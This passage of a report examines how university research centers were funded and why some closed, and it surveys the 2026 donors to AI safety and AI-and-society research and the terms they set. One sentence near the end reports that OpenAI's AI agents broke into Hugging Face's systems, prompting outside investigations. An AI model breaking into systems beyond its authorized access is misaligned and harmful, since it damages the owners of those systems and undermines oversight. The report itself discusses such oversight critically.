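| Endowment plus the promised $30,000 | $67,500 | 84% |

The program would have been poorer even if Cornell had kept its word. Consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so by 1978 the program would have needed about $117,000 a year to buy what $80,000 bought in 1973.

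Cornell never paid the $30,000 a year it had promised. An endowment with a 5 percent payout would need $600,000 to produce that income, so the promise was worth more than Ford's contribution to the endowment. If Cornell had paid it every year from 1979 to 2025, raising it only with inflation, the program would have received about $7 million in 2025 dollars. Another part of the university provided some office space and administrative help, though less of both over time.

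In 1983 Judith Reppy, a member of the program, discovered the commitment. Robert Barker, a Cornell vice president, then drafted a memo saying that the university might be "delinquent". In 2016 members of the program were still trying, without success, to get administrators to acknowledge the obligation. Their program stood to gain the money, but Barker, an administrator himself, had read the agreement the same way.

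Ford seems never to have asked whether Cornell was paying. Bundy, who had run Ford's arms control program largely as a personal project, left the foundation in 1979, the year after the agreement. As Ford's interests changed, its staff would have had little reason to check an old letter about a small endowment. Ford's strongest remedy was to demand the endowment back, which would have hurt Cornell's program more than the university. The program could hardly enforce the terms itself, because it was part of Cornell, which had broken them.

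MacArthur later asked for a promise that was easier to check. Starting in 2002, it paid universities to create posts for scientists who would work on security policy, if they agreed to fund the posts afterwards. This was easier to check because a department notices when a professor's salary stops, while an annual transfer can go unpaid for years before anyone realizes. Many recipients used the money for posts they already had, but Cornell created a new one.

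Cornell's program, now an institute named after Reppy, still holds the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported. MacArthur supported the program for about 25 years. The endowment kept it from depending wholly on such grants but was far too small to replace them.

### When the donors left

*Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur vice president, counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Twenty of the 50 departures came before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War, the usual explanation, does not explain all of them. MacArthur's entry in 1984 had roughly doubled the field's foundation money, so scholars were coming to depend on fewer and larger donors even when funding was plentiful.

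Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted they had contributed much to its successes. Wallerstein said many analysts believed that "private support probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War. Ford turned toward domestic problems in the early 1990s, but Persbo and Seyle date its withdrawal from the field, and that of the W. Alton Jones Foundation, to the following decade. Ford may have left in stages.

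MacArthur kept funding nuclear work, and by the 2010s it dominated the field. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Its 2015 to 2020 nuclear program aimed for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and rules by 2025, and for countries to commit by 2030 to negotiating an end to the production and stockpiling of weapons-usable material. The foundation awarded $100.8 million through 228 grants and hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the results.

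In 2020 the consultants found no "clear line of sight" from the program's work to its longer-term goals. They did find progress on short-term aims and many credible policy proposals. They attributed part of the deterioration in nuclear diplomacy to weaker American leadership. The foundation warned readers not to treat the evaluation as a verdict on its grantees or the wider field.

Few university centers could have passed such a test. Grantees can train analysts, arrange private talks between countries and work out how inspectors would verify an agreement, but they cannot make governments sign one. The foundation had also chosen the deadline. Ford's stated aim in 1973 was to train experts and renew the field's ideas, which a university could achieve by itself.

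Staff changes also weakened the program's position. By mid-2020 MacArthur had a new president, and its lead nuclear officer had left for another foundation, so there was reportedly nobody senior to defend the program when the board reviewed it. At the end of that year, the foundation decided to end it. As with Ford, a large program had depended on the interest of a few people.

MacArthur put about $30 million into a final round of nuclear grants before it left the field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) is a rare account of what happens to a field when its main donor leaves. Ten core organizations shared $12.8 million in flexible funding, and nearly half had found some replacement money by 2024, but most worried that they could not keep working as before. A few grantees observed that women and people of color who had recently joined the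 field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The final grants were partly meant to bring in such people, so MacArthur's departure undid some of that progress. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan its exit from the start.

### Nuclear policy money in 2025 and 2026

Toma expected new donors to cover most of the loss, leaving a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which calls itself the largest remaining private funder of the field, brought in some of them. In April 2025 it organized a consortium with Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which advise donors on reducing catastrophic risks, and the peace organization PAX sapiens. Carnegie put the starting fund at up to $10.2 million, including an anonymous donor's share, and acknowledged that support for nuclear research had "dwindled"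 (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025).

The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers chose 12 of the nearly 500 applicants to its first call for proposals, about one in forty, and gave them $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Only three of the twelve lead organizations were universities (MIT, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin), and they received 27 percent of the money. The ratio is only a rough sign of how scarce funding is, because many proposals were presumably weak and people apply more readily to a new fund.

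Carnegie also makes its own grants. Seven organizations received $3.2 million for work on new technologies and nuclear risk, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025). Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) includes $800,000 for Princeton and $600,000 for Harvard, as well as Carnegie's part of the consortium's awards. Without double counting, the three rounds total $13.9 million, slightly less than MacArthur alone used to give in an average year. This total excludes donors who give separately, such as Ploughshares, a fund devoted to nuclear issues. In Ploughshares' *2025 Annual Report* (2025), its president, Emma Belcher, called the field's funding "dangerously low relative to the risks". Belcher raises money for the cause, but Carnegie describes the decline in much the same way.

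The terms have changed along with the amounts. Ford gave Harvard money for a center, while most of the new money pays for named projects. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice of the consortium's second round, lets applicants build on existing work but requires "a meaningful advance in scope, reach, or approach". A center that only wants to keep its experts employed therefore has to present their work as new.

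Government funding was no more secure. In 2008 the Pentagon started the Minerva Research Initiative, which paid university social scientists to study security. It usually spent $15 million to $20 million a year, but in 2024 it awarded $46.8 million. That was about as much as Toma's estimate of all private spending on nuclear issues, though Minerva covered a much wider range of subjects. The Trump administration ended Minerva in 2025 and dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace.

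Other centers found donors with different politics. Foundations set up by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, libertarians who distrusted American military intervention, spent about $25 million on university security centers between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and MIT together accepted $3.7 million from them in 2017. Steven Miller, the editor of Harvard's journal, argued that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. Cornell's institute declined to seek a Koch grant. Its founder, Franklin Long, had been willing to take money from a fortune made by harming society only if the person who made it was dead. Both Koch brothers were still alive at the time.

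### New subjects and new donors

The Kennedy Institute at Georgetown lasted partly by widening its subject. It began with medical ethics, reproduction and population. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *About the Institute* now describes a Center for Digital Ethics, an Environmental Justice Commons and an Emergent Ethics Network, which the institute runs with another Georgetown center. The institute could change direction without losing its scholars because philosophers such as Tom Beauchamp had tenure in a department, and its early library and courses remained useful to those who came later.

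Harvard's internet center, the Berkman Center, had a broad subject from the beginning and kept finding donors. According to the center, the MacArthur Foundation gave it $4 million for its second decade in the 2007–08 academic year, the largest foundation gift in its history. MacArthur was then still the main funder of nuclear policy work. In 2008 Harvard changed the center from a law school unit to a university-wide one, which gave it possible allies and collaborators in every faculty.

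In 2016 Michael Klein, a lawyer who had co-founded the property data company CoStar, gave $15 million to the Berkman Center, which became the Berkman Klein Center. After inflation, his gift was about twice the size of the Berkmans'. The center's *Michael R. Klein Supports Future of Cyberspace Exploration and Study* describes it as "vital core support" that would also pay for new programs. If Harvard invested the whole sum, a 5 percent payout would yield $750,000 a year. Within months, as donors were turning to AI, the center was also helping to run the $27 million fund for AI ethics.

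Klein, like Jack Berkman, had graduated from the law school, in his case with a master's degree, and he had already endowed a professorship there. His $15 million was the largest individual gift to the school's fundraising campaign at the time. Arms control centers had relied mostly on a few foundations, whose boards could decide together that the subject no longer mattered. A rich law school has thousands of graduates who may give for their own reasons, including gratitude, and fundraisers who know how to find them. This advantage comes more from the host than from the center, so a center at a poorer university could not easily copy it.

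### The closure at Oxford

A center can also close while donors are still offering it money. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the danger that advanced AI might destroy it. The institute's first funding, enough for a few researchers for three years, was part of a gift of more than £70 million that James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, made to the university. Oxford closed the institute nineteen years after its founding, on 16 April 2024.

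In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. A fundraising freeze is an unusual cause of decline for a donor-funded center, because the university was turning away the money that had kept the institute going.

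*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* draws on Ough's interviews with many of the people involved. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and hold conferences, while the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals and hired people for decades at a time. Staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A donor offered to pay, but the project needed outside software engineers and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

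The faculty had its own complaints. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Its staff traveled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card. These problems were small, but a former member wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the institute's program for young scholars, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

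The donors could not settle the dispute. Staff asked Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest funder, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but the university reacted badly. In January 2023 a critic found a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996. Bostrom apologized, and Oxford suspended him during an investigation that cleared him in August. Until then he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. By Bostrom's account, officials told him that the email had played no part in the closure and that they lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

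Most of this account comes from the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) side, because the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed and Oxford issued only a short statement about reviewing its research structures. The faculty evidently could tolerate a center that studied large questions about the future, since the Global Priorities Institute did so and was still there when Ough wrote in November 2024. Ough describes that institute as easier for academics to recognize as philosophy. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down* excerpts a final report in which Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, compared FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

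Senior staff at the Future of Humanity Institute considered appointing a chief executive, moving the institute to a college or the physics department, and leaving Oxford. They stayed partly because they valued the university's name. Some researchers had already left to form the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, so the institute's work on AI governance continued after it closed. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

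### The dispute over Stanford's observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied abuse of social media, including the spread of false claims about elections. Conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they had conspired with the federal government to censor speech. House Republicans subpoenaed documents, with requests that covered students as well as staff. Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal defense. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the observatory had lost its top leaders and faced an uncertain future.

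The Stanford Internet Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left that position in November 2023, and the following June the university did not renew the contract of its research director, Renée DiResta. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that other members of the eight-person team were looking for new jobs and that the lab would do no more research on elections. Stanford disputed this. The observatory said the university had not closed it because of outside pressure, though its founding grants would "soon be exhausted". Its child safety work, journal, conference and teaching group would continue under Jeff Hancock, a communication professor. Stanford also said some staff would keep studying the psychology of misinformation in the 2024 election.

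Both explanations can be true. The observatory began with temporary grants, so it would have needed new donors after five years in any case, and donors might well hesitate to fund work that attracts subpoenas. Stanford kept the research on child safety, which fewer people oppose than research on election claims, and this gives some support to the political explanation. But the work that survived also fits Hancock's own interests. Without the university's correspondence with donors, it is hard to say how much grant money the observatory lost because of the lawsuits.

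### Four kinds of cause

The centers that shrank or closed did so for reasons that usually came in combination:

| Center or field | Outcome | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell's Peace Studies Program | Survived with a smaller income | Money | University politics: Cornell ignored its promise |
| Nuclear policy centers after MacArthur | Fewer and shorter grants | Money | Outside politics: failing arms control. Loss of allies inside the foundation |
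| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed in 2024 | University politics | The founder's suspension |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Lost its leaders and much of its election work | Outside politics, probably | Money, and the founder's departure |

An endowment protects mainly against the first of these causes. It would have helped Stanford's observatory through a gap between grants, but a larger endowment at Oxford would still have left the faculty in charge of contracts and hiring. An endowment also doesn't ensure that a university keeps the promises attached to it, as Cornell's program found.

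Centers have rarely closed just because they lost a founder. André Hellegers died in 1979, eight years after the Kennedy Institute opened, and the institute continued. Lawrence Lessig left Harvard's Berkman Center for Stanford within a few years of its founding, but Jonathan Zittrain, who had helped start it as a student, was its faculty director by 2016. A founder's departure does more damage when it leaves nobody who can deal with the university. Oxford suspended the one person it was willing to talk to, and at Stanford a professor with his own agenda took over the work.

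The centers that lasted also did things their universities wanted. Georgetown's philosophers taught degree courses, Harvard's law students worked in the internet center's clinic for academic credit, and the arms control center helped build a new school of government. Bostrom spared his researchers from teaching so that they could think, which may have helped their work but gave the faculty fewer reasons to want them. Stanford's observatory did teach, and its teaching survived.

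## Who pays for university AI safety and society programs now, and on what terms?

In 2026 wealthy individuals, foundations, a state government and AI companies promised money for university research on AI, and the companies promised by far the most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, more than seven times as much as the 2017 fund for AI ethics. Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI systems, pledged $250 million worth of computing time to British AI safety researchers. Only one of the new centers, at Santa Clara University in California, is known to have an endowment. Most of the others will have to raise more money within a few years, and the amount they can raise will depend partly on how well AI companies do.

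Some of this money pays for work on AI safety, including catastrophic risk (the danger that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control). The rest pays for work on ethics, jobs and society.

### Safety and catastrophic risk

In January 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Hochul's office called the donors' gift "seed funding". SUNY's share is a capital investment, which usually pays for buildings and equipment. In return for SUNY's money, Binghamton agreed to rebrand itself to fit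 SUNY's name and logo more closely.

Binghamton University reported that, in the same fiscal year, it combined an anonymous $22 million gift for athletics with $11 million from the state to create a $33 million endowment for athletes' scholarships. If it had invested the AI donors' $30 million in the same way, a 4.5 percent payout would yield $1.35 million a year, or about $17,000 for each of the 80 scientists in the center's network. Spending the gift over five years would provide $6 million a year, or $75,000 per scientist. Spending it quickly makes sense if the donors think the most important decisions about AI will come soon, but the center would need new funding in the early 2030s.

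By the time the center opened in November, it had become a statewide network whose members stay at their own universities. Its interim directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), the center will test the most advanced models and recruit researchers in areas including the mathematical limits of AI, the behavior of systems that act on their own, and biosecurity. Secunda called for "independent, rigorous research" but doesn't appear to have chosen these topics. The state may have more influence over them. At its request, the center will work with the office that administers a New York law requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027. Arms control centers and bioethicists also came to study what officials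 needed to know.

Most foundation money for work on catastrophic risk comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that it gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group. The group will mainly study "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. It will also study how to weigh the interests of people, animals and perhaps AI systems. Its leaders, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, worked on similar questions at Oxford. They can choose their own problems within this broad field, and the donor had little need to direct philosophers who already shared its interests.

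Good Ventures does much of its giving through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it was the Future of Humanity Institute's largest funder. One of its calls for grant proposals, on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, offers $100,000 to $1 million for new hires, research programs or very small new organizations, and up to $10 million for larger ones. According to *Co-Efficient Giving*, a University at Albany summary for the university's own researchers, the funder is especially keen to seed new organizations and lets grantees spend at most 10 percent on indirect costs. These are a university's general expenses, such as buildings, libraries and accounting, and American research universities often charge the federal government an extra 50 percent on top of the cost of the research to cover them. The cap puts more of the donor's money into research but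 leaves little for a dean who hosts a center on such grants, which may matter when the center needs the dean's support.

Nvidia's gift, announced in October 2026, is entirely in kind. The company will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British firms that rent out its chips, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper. The recipients include Imperial and a research laboratory founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London. Nvidia chose the research field, which is the safety and security of AI "agents" that carry out tasks with little supervision. Imperial has not said which projects or departments will benefit.

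The $250 million in computing time is worth less than the same sum in cash, because a laboratory can't pay salaries with it. It also presumably costs Nvidia less to supply than customers would pay for it. The gift favors research that needs many chips. It suits people who agree with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI safety is an "essential engineering challenge", but it would be of little use to someone studying whether companies should release such agents at all.

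### Jobs, ethics and society

Anthropic announced its Economic Futures Research Fund in June 2026 with what it called an initial investment of $200 million. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) noted that details were scant, but the company provided many of them in July. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how to retrain workers, income support for people who lose their jobs, ways of giving workers a share in AI's profits, and public investment. Applicants may also propose other subjects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own behalf.

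Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million, so the fund could pay for as few as seven projects or as many as forty. MacArthur's nuclear program spread its money over hundreds of much smaller grants. Anthropic's earlier economics program offered $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of credit for using Claude, for studies that researchers could finish in six months. The company moved to large grants because it thought they would achieve more and found many small ones hard to manage. Large randomized trials, which compare people who get some form of help with similar people who don't, do cost millions. But the minimum excludes a historian or sociologist who needs a year's salary, unless a larger organization passes some of the money on.

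Anthropic wants grantees to publish what they learn at milestones, because a trial's final results may come too late to help. The July agenda doesn't specify who will choose the grantees, who will own the data, or whether the company may see papers before publication. The grant contracts may settle those terms, which matter more than the list of topics for judging whether a researcher could publish a finding that embarrassed the company.

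The topics are less favorable to Anthropic than one might expect. They include whether governments should tax computing or AI companies' profits, and who would end up paying. But all five priorities concern how society should adapt to AI, not how fast companies should release it. A scholar could propose that question, but researchers who need money usually start with the funder's list.

Under its Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, so a project that ran for a full year would get $115,000. Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement also get access to data on how people use OpenAI's products, but they never see users' conversations. They must share interim findings with the company's economists and publish through an agreed "review path". OpenAI says researchers keep their independence in study design and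 analysis, and that it will coordinate publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

A company that shares data about its customers has good reason to check papers for privacy. Checking for accuracy is hard to object to in principle, but the company and the researcher may disagree about what is accurate. "Appropriate context" could cover almost anything. OpenAI's published terms neither give it a veto nor rule one out, and they are preliminary. Only a signed contract will bind either side. Even without a veto, the published research could become biased if unwelcome papers took longer to clear the review, as Oostrom found with drug trials. It will take several years of published and unpublished projects to tell whether this happens.

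OpenAI also chooses among applicants partly by how well they fit its team's priority questions and use its data. To its credit, those questions include whether AI is concentrating economic power in a few firms, which Anthropic's five priorities omit. Smaller programs run by companies promise more freedom. For example, Anthropic set aside $5 million for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing and said grantees would work "fully independently" and publish their tests for any developer to use.

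The Mellon Foundation, which supports the humanities, operates on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 it gave $1.8 million to a network led by Emory University in Atlanta, following $1.3 million in 2023, according to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026). Lauren Klein, a professor of English and data science, leads the project, whose partners include Clark Atlanta University and Georgia Tech. The project studies whether people can use AI ethically and equitably at all before studying how. Rodrigo Ochigame complained in 2019 that well-funded research on ethical AI usually skipped the question of whether.

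The Atlanta network and Anthropic's fund overlap on one subject, workers who lose their jobs to AI. The network paid for an ethnographic study of gaps in training for displaced workers in Atlanta, one of several community projects that shared a little over $150,000. Anthropic would normally spend at least $5 million on a single trial of a retraining scheme. The ethnographer may learn why people don't enroll in training, which a trial of those who did enroll could miss, but only the trial can show whether the training worked. Officials will probably hear far more about the trial.

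Santa Clara's center, announced in April 2026, is mainly for building and applying AI, though it will also study fairness, safety and privacy. Debora Shoquist, a graduate who runs Nvidia's operations and has been a university trustee since 2023, paid for it. Her gift covers endowed professorships and startup costs, according to Santa Clara University (2026), which did not give the amount. The university plans to hire an industry leader as executive director and appoint an advisory board of industry leaders to help keep the center focused on responsible and applied research. There is no evidence that Shoquist asked for any of this, and the university may want industry ties because its students look for work in Silicon Valley. But the center's donor, director and advisers will all come from industry, so its independence will depend largely on professors whose salaries the endowment secures.

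In June, Boston College announced the Krantz Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Humanity, which will draw on the university's Jesuit teaching (Bergen 2026, *BC To Launch New Krantz Institute for AI, Ethics, and Humanity*). Santa Clara is also a Jesuit university. At Georgetown in 1971, the university's religion influenced who joined the first bioethics institute more than the donor did, and the same may happen at these centers.

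| Program | Donor | Amount | Form | Who sets the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI center | Secunda and others; SUNY | $30 million; $25 million | Start-up gift; capital funding | The center, with requests from the state |
| LSE's research group | Good Ventures | $5.3 million | Gift | Its philosophers, within a broad field |
| British safety laboratories | Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Computing, in kind | Nvidia chose the field |
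| Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic | $200 million | Grants, mostly $5–30 million | Anthropic lists priorities; applicants may propose others |
| Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI | Up to $115,000 a project | Grants and data | OpenAI lists questions; applicants may propose others |
| Atlanta AI network | Mellon | $1.8 million | Grant | The network's scholars |
| Santa Clara's center | Shoquist | Not announced | Part endowment, part start-up money | The university, advised by industry |

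Of the $512 million in program totals that the donors have announced, the two companies account for 88 percent and the two foundations for about 1 percent. These shares are rough because the table leaves out many grants, including most of what Coefficient Giving spends, and some of Anthropic's money will go to organizations outside universities. Companies also tend to announce one large total, while foundations announce many small grants. But even if the foundations' total were ten times larger, the companies' total would still be far higher.

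### Computing and access to models

Universities can't easily study the most advanced AI systems without help from the companies that build them. A researcher usually tests a leading model by sending text to the company's servers and paying for each answer. The company keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, to itself. Outsiders therefore can't look inside the model or retrain it, and the company may replace it before they finish their study.

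Companies reduce the cost by giving away credits. OpenAI launched its NextGenAI program in 2025 and promised 15 research institutions $50 million in funding, computing and credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic has given free credits to scientists since May 2025, and its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 organizations that joined as partners. The program's official rules give Anthropic sole discretion over who is eligible, so it could turn down a critic without giving a reason, although there is no evidence that it has.

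An intermediary can weaken this control. The University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute awards up to $100,000 in Claude credits, which recipients must spend within a year. According to its *Claude API Credit Award*, the institute adds no restrictions beyond Anthropic's own, and Anthropic does not train its models on the prompts. But the credits can be used only for Claude, which gives recipients a reason to study it rather than a rival's model. They also have a reason to design projects that end when the credits run out.

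Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, has made the broadest version of this argument, which Shah summarizes in *The steep cost of capture*. She argues that work on large language models requires donated data and computing, so academics need close ties to industry to succeed. To keep those ties, they praise the technology and shun skeptics, and their apparent impartiality then helps the companies win public money. The claim that academics depend on industry is convincing, and it fits the finding by Aitken and colleagues that academics who study language processing mostly rely on companies' models. The claim that this dependence leads them to praise the technology and shun skeptics is weaker for safety research, since finding faults in companies' models is much of what safety researchers do. They might still avoid the faults that would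 most anger a company whose access they need next year.

New York has the clearest public alternative to company money. Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state, universities and private donors, is building a shared computing center at the University at Buffalo. Secunda, who paid for the new research center, also chairs Empire AI's board, so this alternative depends to some extent on one donor. Empire AI's computers will let New York's researchers train models and examine any whose weights are public, but won't give them the weights of closed models made by Anthropic or OpenAI. The state's new law requires companies to report on their safety measures, but a published report gives researchers much less than access to the model would. Hochul said at the launch that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," but the center may need the companies' consent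 to do the testing she promised.

### Money tied to AI shares

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects much of the new philanthropic money to come from people who own shares in AI companies, although philanthropy was supposed to offer independence from those companies. In the Semafor interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he called setting limits on AI "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move too slowly and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves.

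Early employees of Anthropic and OpenAI hold very valuable shares that are hard to sell while the companies are private. Stock exchange listings would make it easier for them to sell shares and give the proceeds away. In June 2026 both companies had recently announced that they were moving toward listings, which were still planned in early September. Stan (2026), in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, reported that Berger projected the listings would add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if both went ahead, an amount he compared to four or five Gates Foundations.

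Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10 percent of that each year would come to $37 billion, close to Berger's figure. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* doubts that donors will give that quickly. Rich people have tended to give about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which on $370 billion would be $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion. Money already set aside for charity may go out faster than other wealth. But many donors use accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction and let them distribute the money later, and wealth advisers are now selling these accounts to Anthropic's staff.

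The amount donors give will rise and fall with the value of a few companies. Suppose a donor keeps $1 billion in one company's shares and gives away 5 percent of their value each year, or $50 million. If the shares lose half their value, the giving falls to $25 million, and centers on short grants will be affected at their next renewal. This would matter less if the shares fell because AI turned out to be less powerful than investors hoped, since the world would then need less safety research. But if they fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, donors would have the least money when the research was most urgent. Donors could avoid much of this risk by selling their shares soon after a listing and investing in something else. MacArthur's diversified endowment allowed it to keep giving through many slumps.

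Some AI safety donors have already lost a fortune this way. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had made many grants when FTX collapsed in 2022, and lawyers then tried to recover some of them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes an argument that this couldn't happen with Anthropic's staff, because they earned their shares legitimately and the company has real products and revenue. That is a good reason not to fear having to return old grants, but it doesn't show that a center can count on new ones.

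Anthropic plans to tie its own giving to its value even more closely. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, with another 2 percent at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. After the first such rise, the fund could hold 7 percent of a company worth 50 percent more, which would more than double the fund's value. Universities may receive none of this money, since the company's examples are large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to the public. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but the fund will be a company that Anthropic owns outright rather than a separate foundation with its own trustees.

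The conflict of interest is clearest when the money pays for scrutiny of AI companies. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If Coefficient Giving comes to rely on Anthropic's shareholders, as seems likely given its popularity with Anthropic's executives, groups like Redwood would investigate OpenAI with money from shareholders in its main rival, and Anthropic with money from Anthropic's own staff. Redwood isn't part of a university, but university centers seek grants from the same foundation. The foundation's staff would stand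 between the shareholders and the grantee, and some shareholders may want strict oversight, so the investigations needn't be weaker, but outsiders would still find it hard to trust a favorable one.

### O'Connor's warning

In September 2026 Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, criticized the rush toward company money in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor 2026), asking what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by accepting Anthropic's $200 million. She has studied how tobacco and other industries influenced research, and she applies that history to AI in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, a post she wrote with Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego. The post supports an open letter on conflicts of interest.

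They argue that a company can distort a field without breaking any academic rule or asking anyone to lie, by funding research on questions whose honest answers suit it. A social media company can fund studies of why users spread false claims and leave its own platform out of them, and a soda company can fund research on exercise. The same could happen with research on AI and jobs. Researchers given $200 million to study retraining and income support would learn a lot about how workers can adjust to AI, and less about what AI companies could do differently.

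The tobacco comparison is weaker in one respect. Unlike the tobacco companies' research council, Anthropic's fund starts from the premise that the company's product may do harm, in this case by causing lasting unemployment. That premise is partly convenient for the company, because investors want to own a technology that can replace much of the workforce. O'Connor and Callender themselves say the fear that industry has captured AI ethics "may or may not be right".

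Their letter makes the modest request that philosophy journals require authors to disclose relevant industry ties, as medical journals do. About 170 people had signed it when the post appeared, and editors of the *Journal of Philosophy* agreed to consider the request. Philosophy had little private money to worry about until recently, and it is now roughly where bioethics was in 2002.

Some of the people the letter is aimed at replied under the post. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but worried about what might follow, such as journals refusing to review papers with industry funding. Callender answered that the goal was transparency, though he thought a complete break was justified in special cases such as tobacco, and noted that his own university puts tobacco money through a special review. Patrick Lin, who also described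 himself as among those affected, signed the letter but asked where the duty to disclose would stop, since he couldn't say who had sponsored every conference trip he had taken in twenty years. He added that if industry ties matter because they can bias a scholar, religion and politics should matter too. O'Connor replied that industries are different because they often enter academic life to protect a dangerous product.

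The companies have offered a different defense, that they cannot answer these questions alone. When Anthropic started its economics program, it said that no single organization, including AI laboratories, could do so. This is true and is a reason to pay outsiders, but it doesn't explain why the company should also choose the questions. Anthropic could have given the $200 million to an independent body to distribute, as MacArthur did with a quarter of its first nuclear grants.

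Disclosure would not expose the kind of influence that worries O'Connor and Callender most. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on philosophers' ties to AI companies, notes that an author with such ties may raise some questions and neglect others, or spend pages on a weak objection and two sentences on a strong one. Readers can check the published argument, but they can't see these choices. Companies also may not need to pay for sympathetic work. Marc Champagne, another commenter on O'Connor and Callender's post, told them not to worry, because on AI "many will rush to do the apologetics for free."

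## Which protections kept centers independent, and would they work for AI safety?

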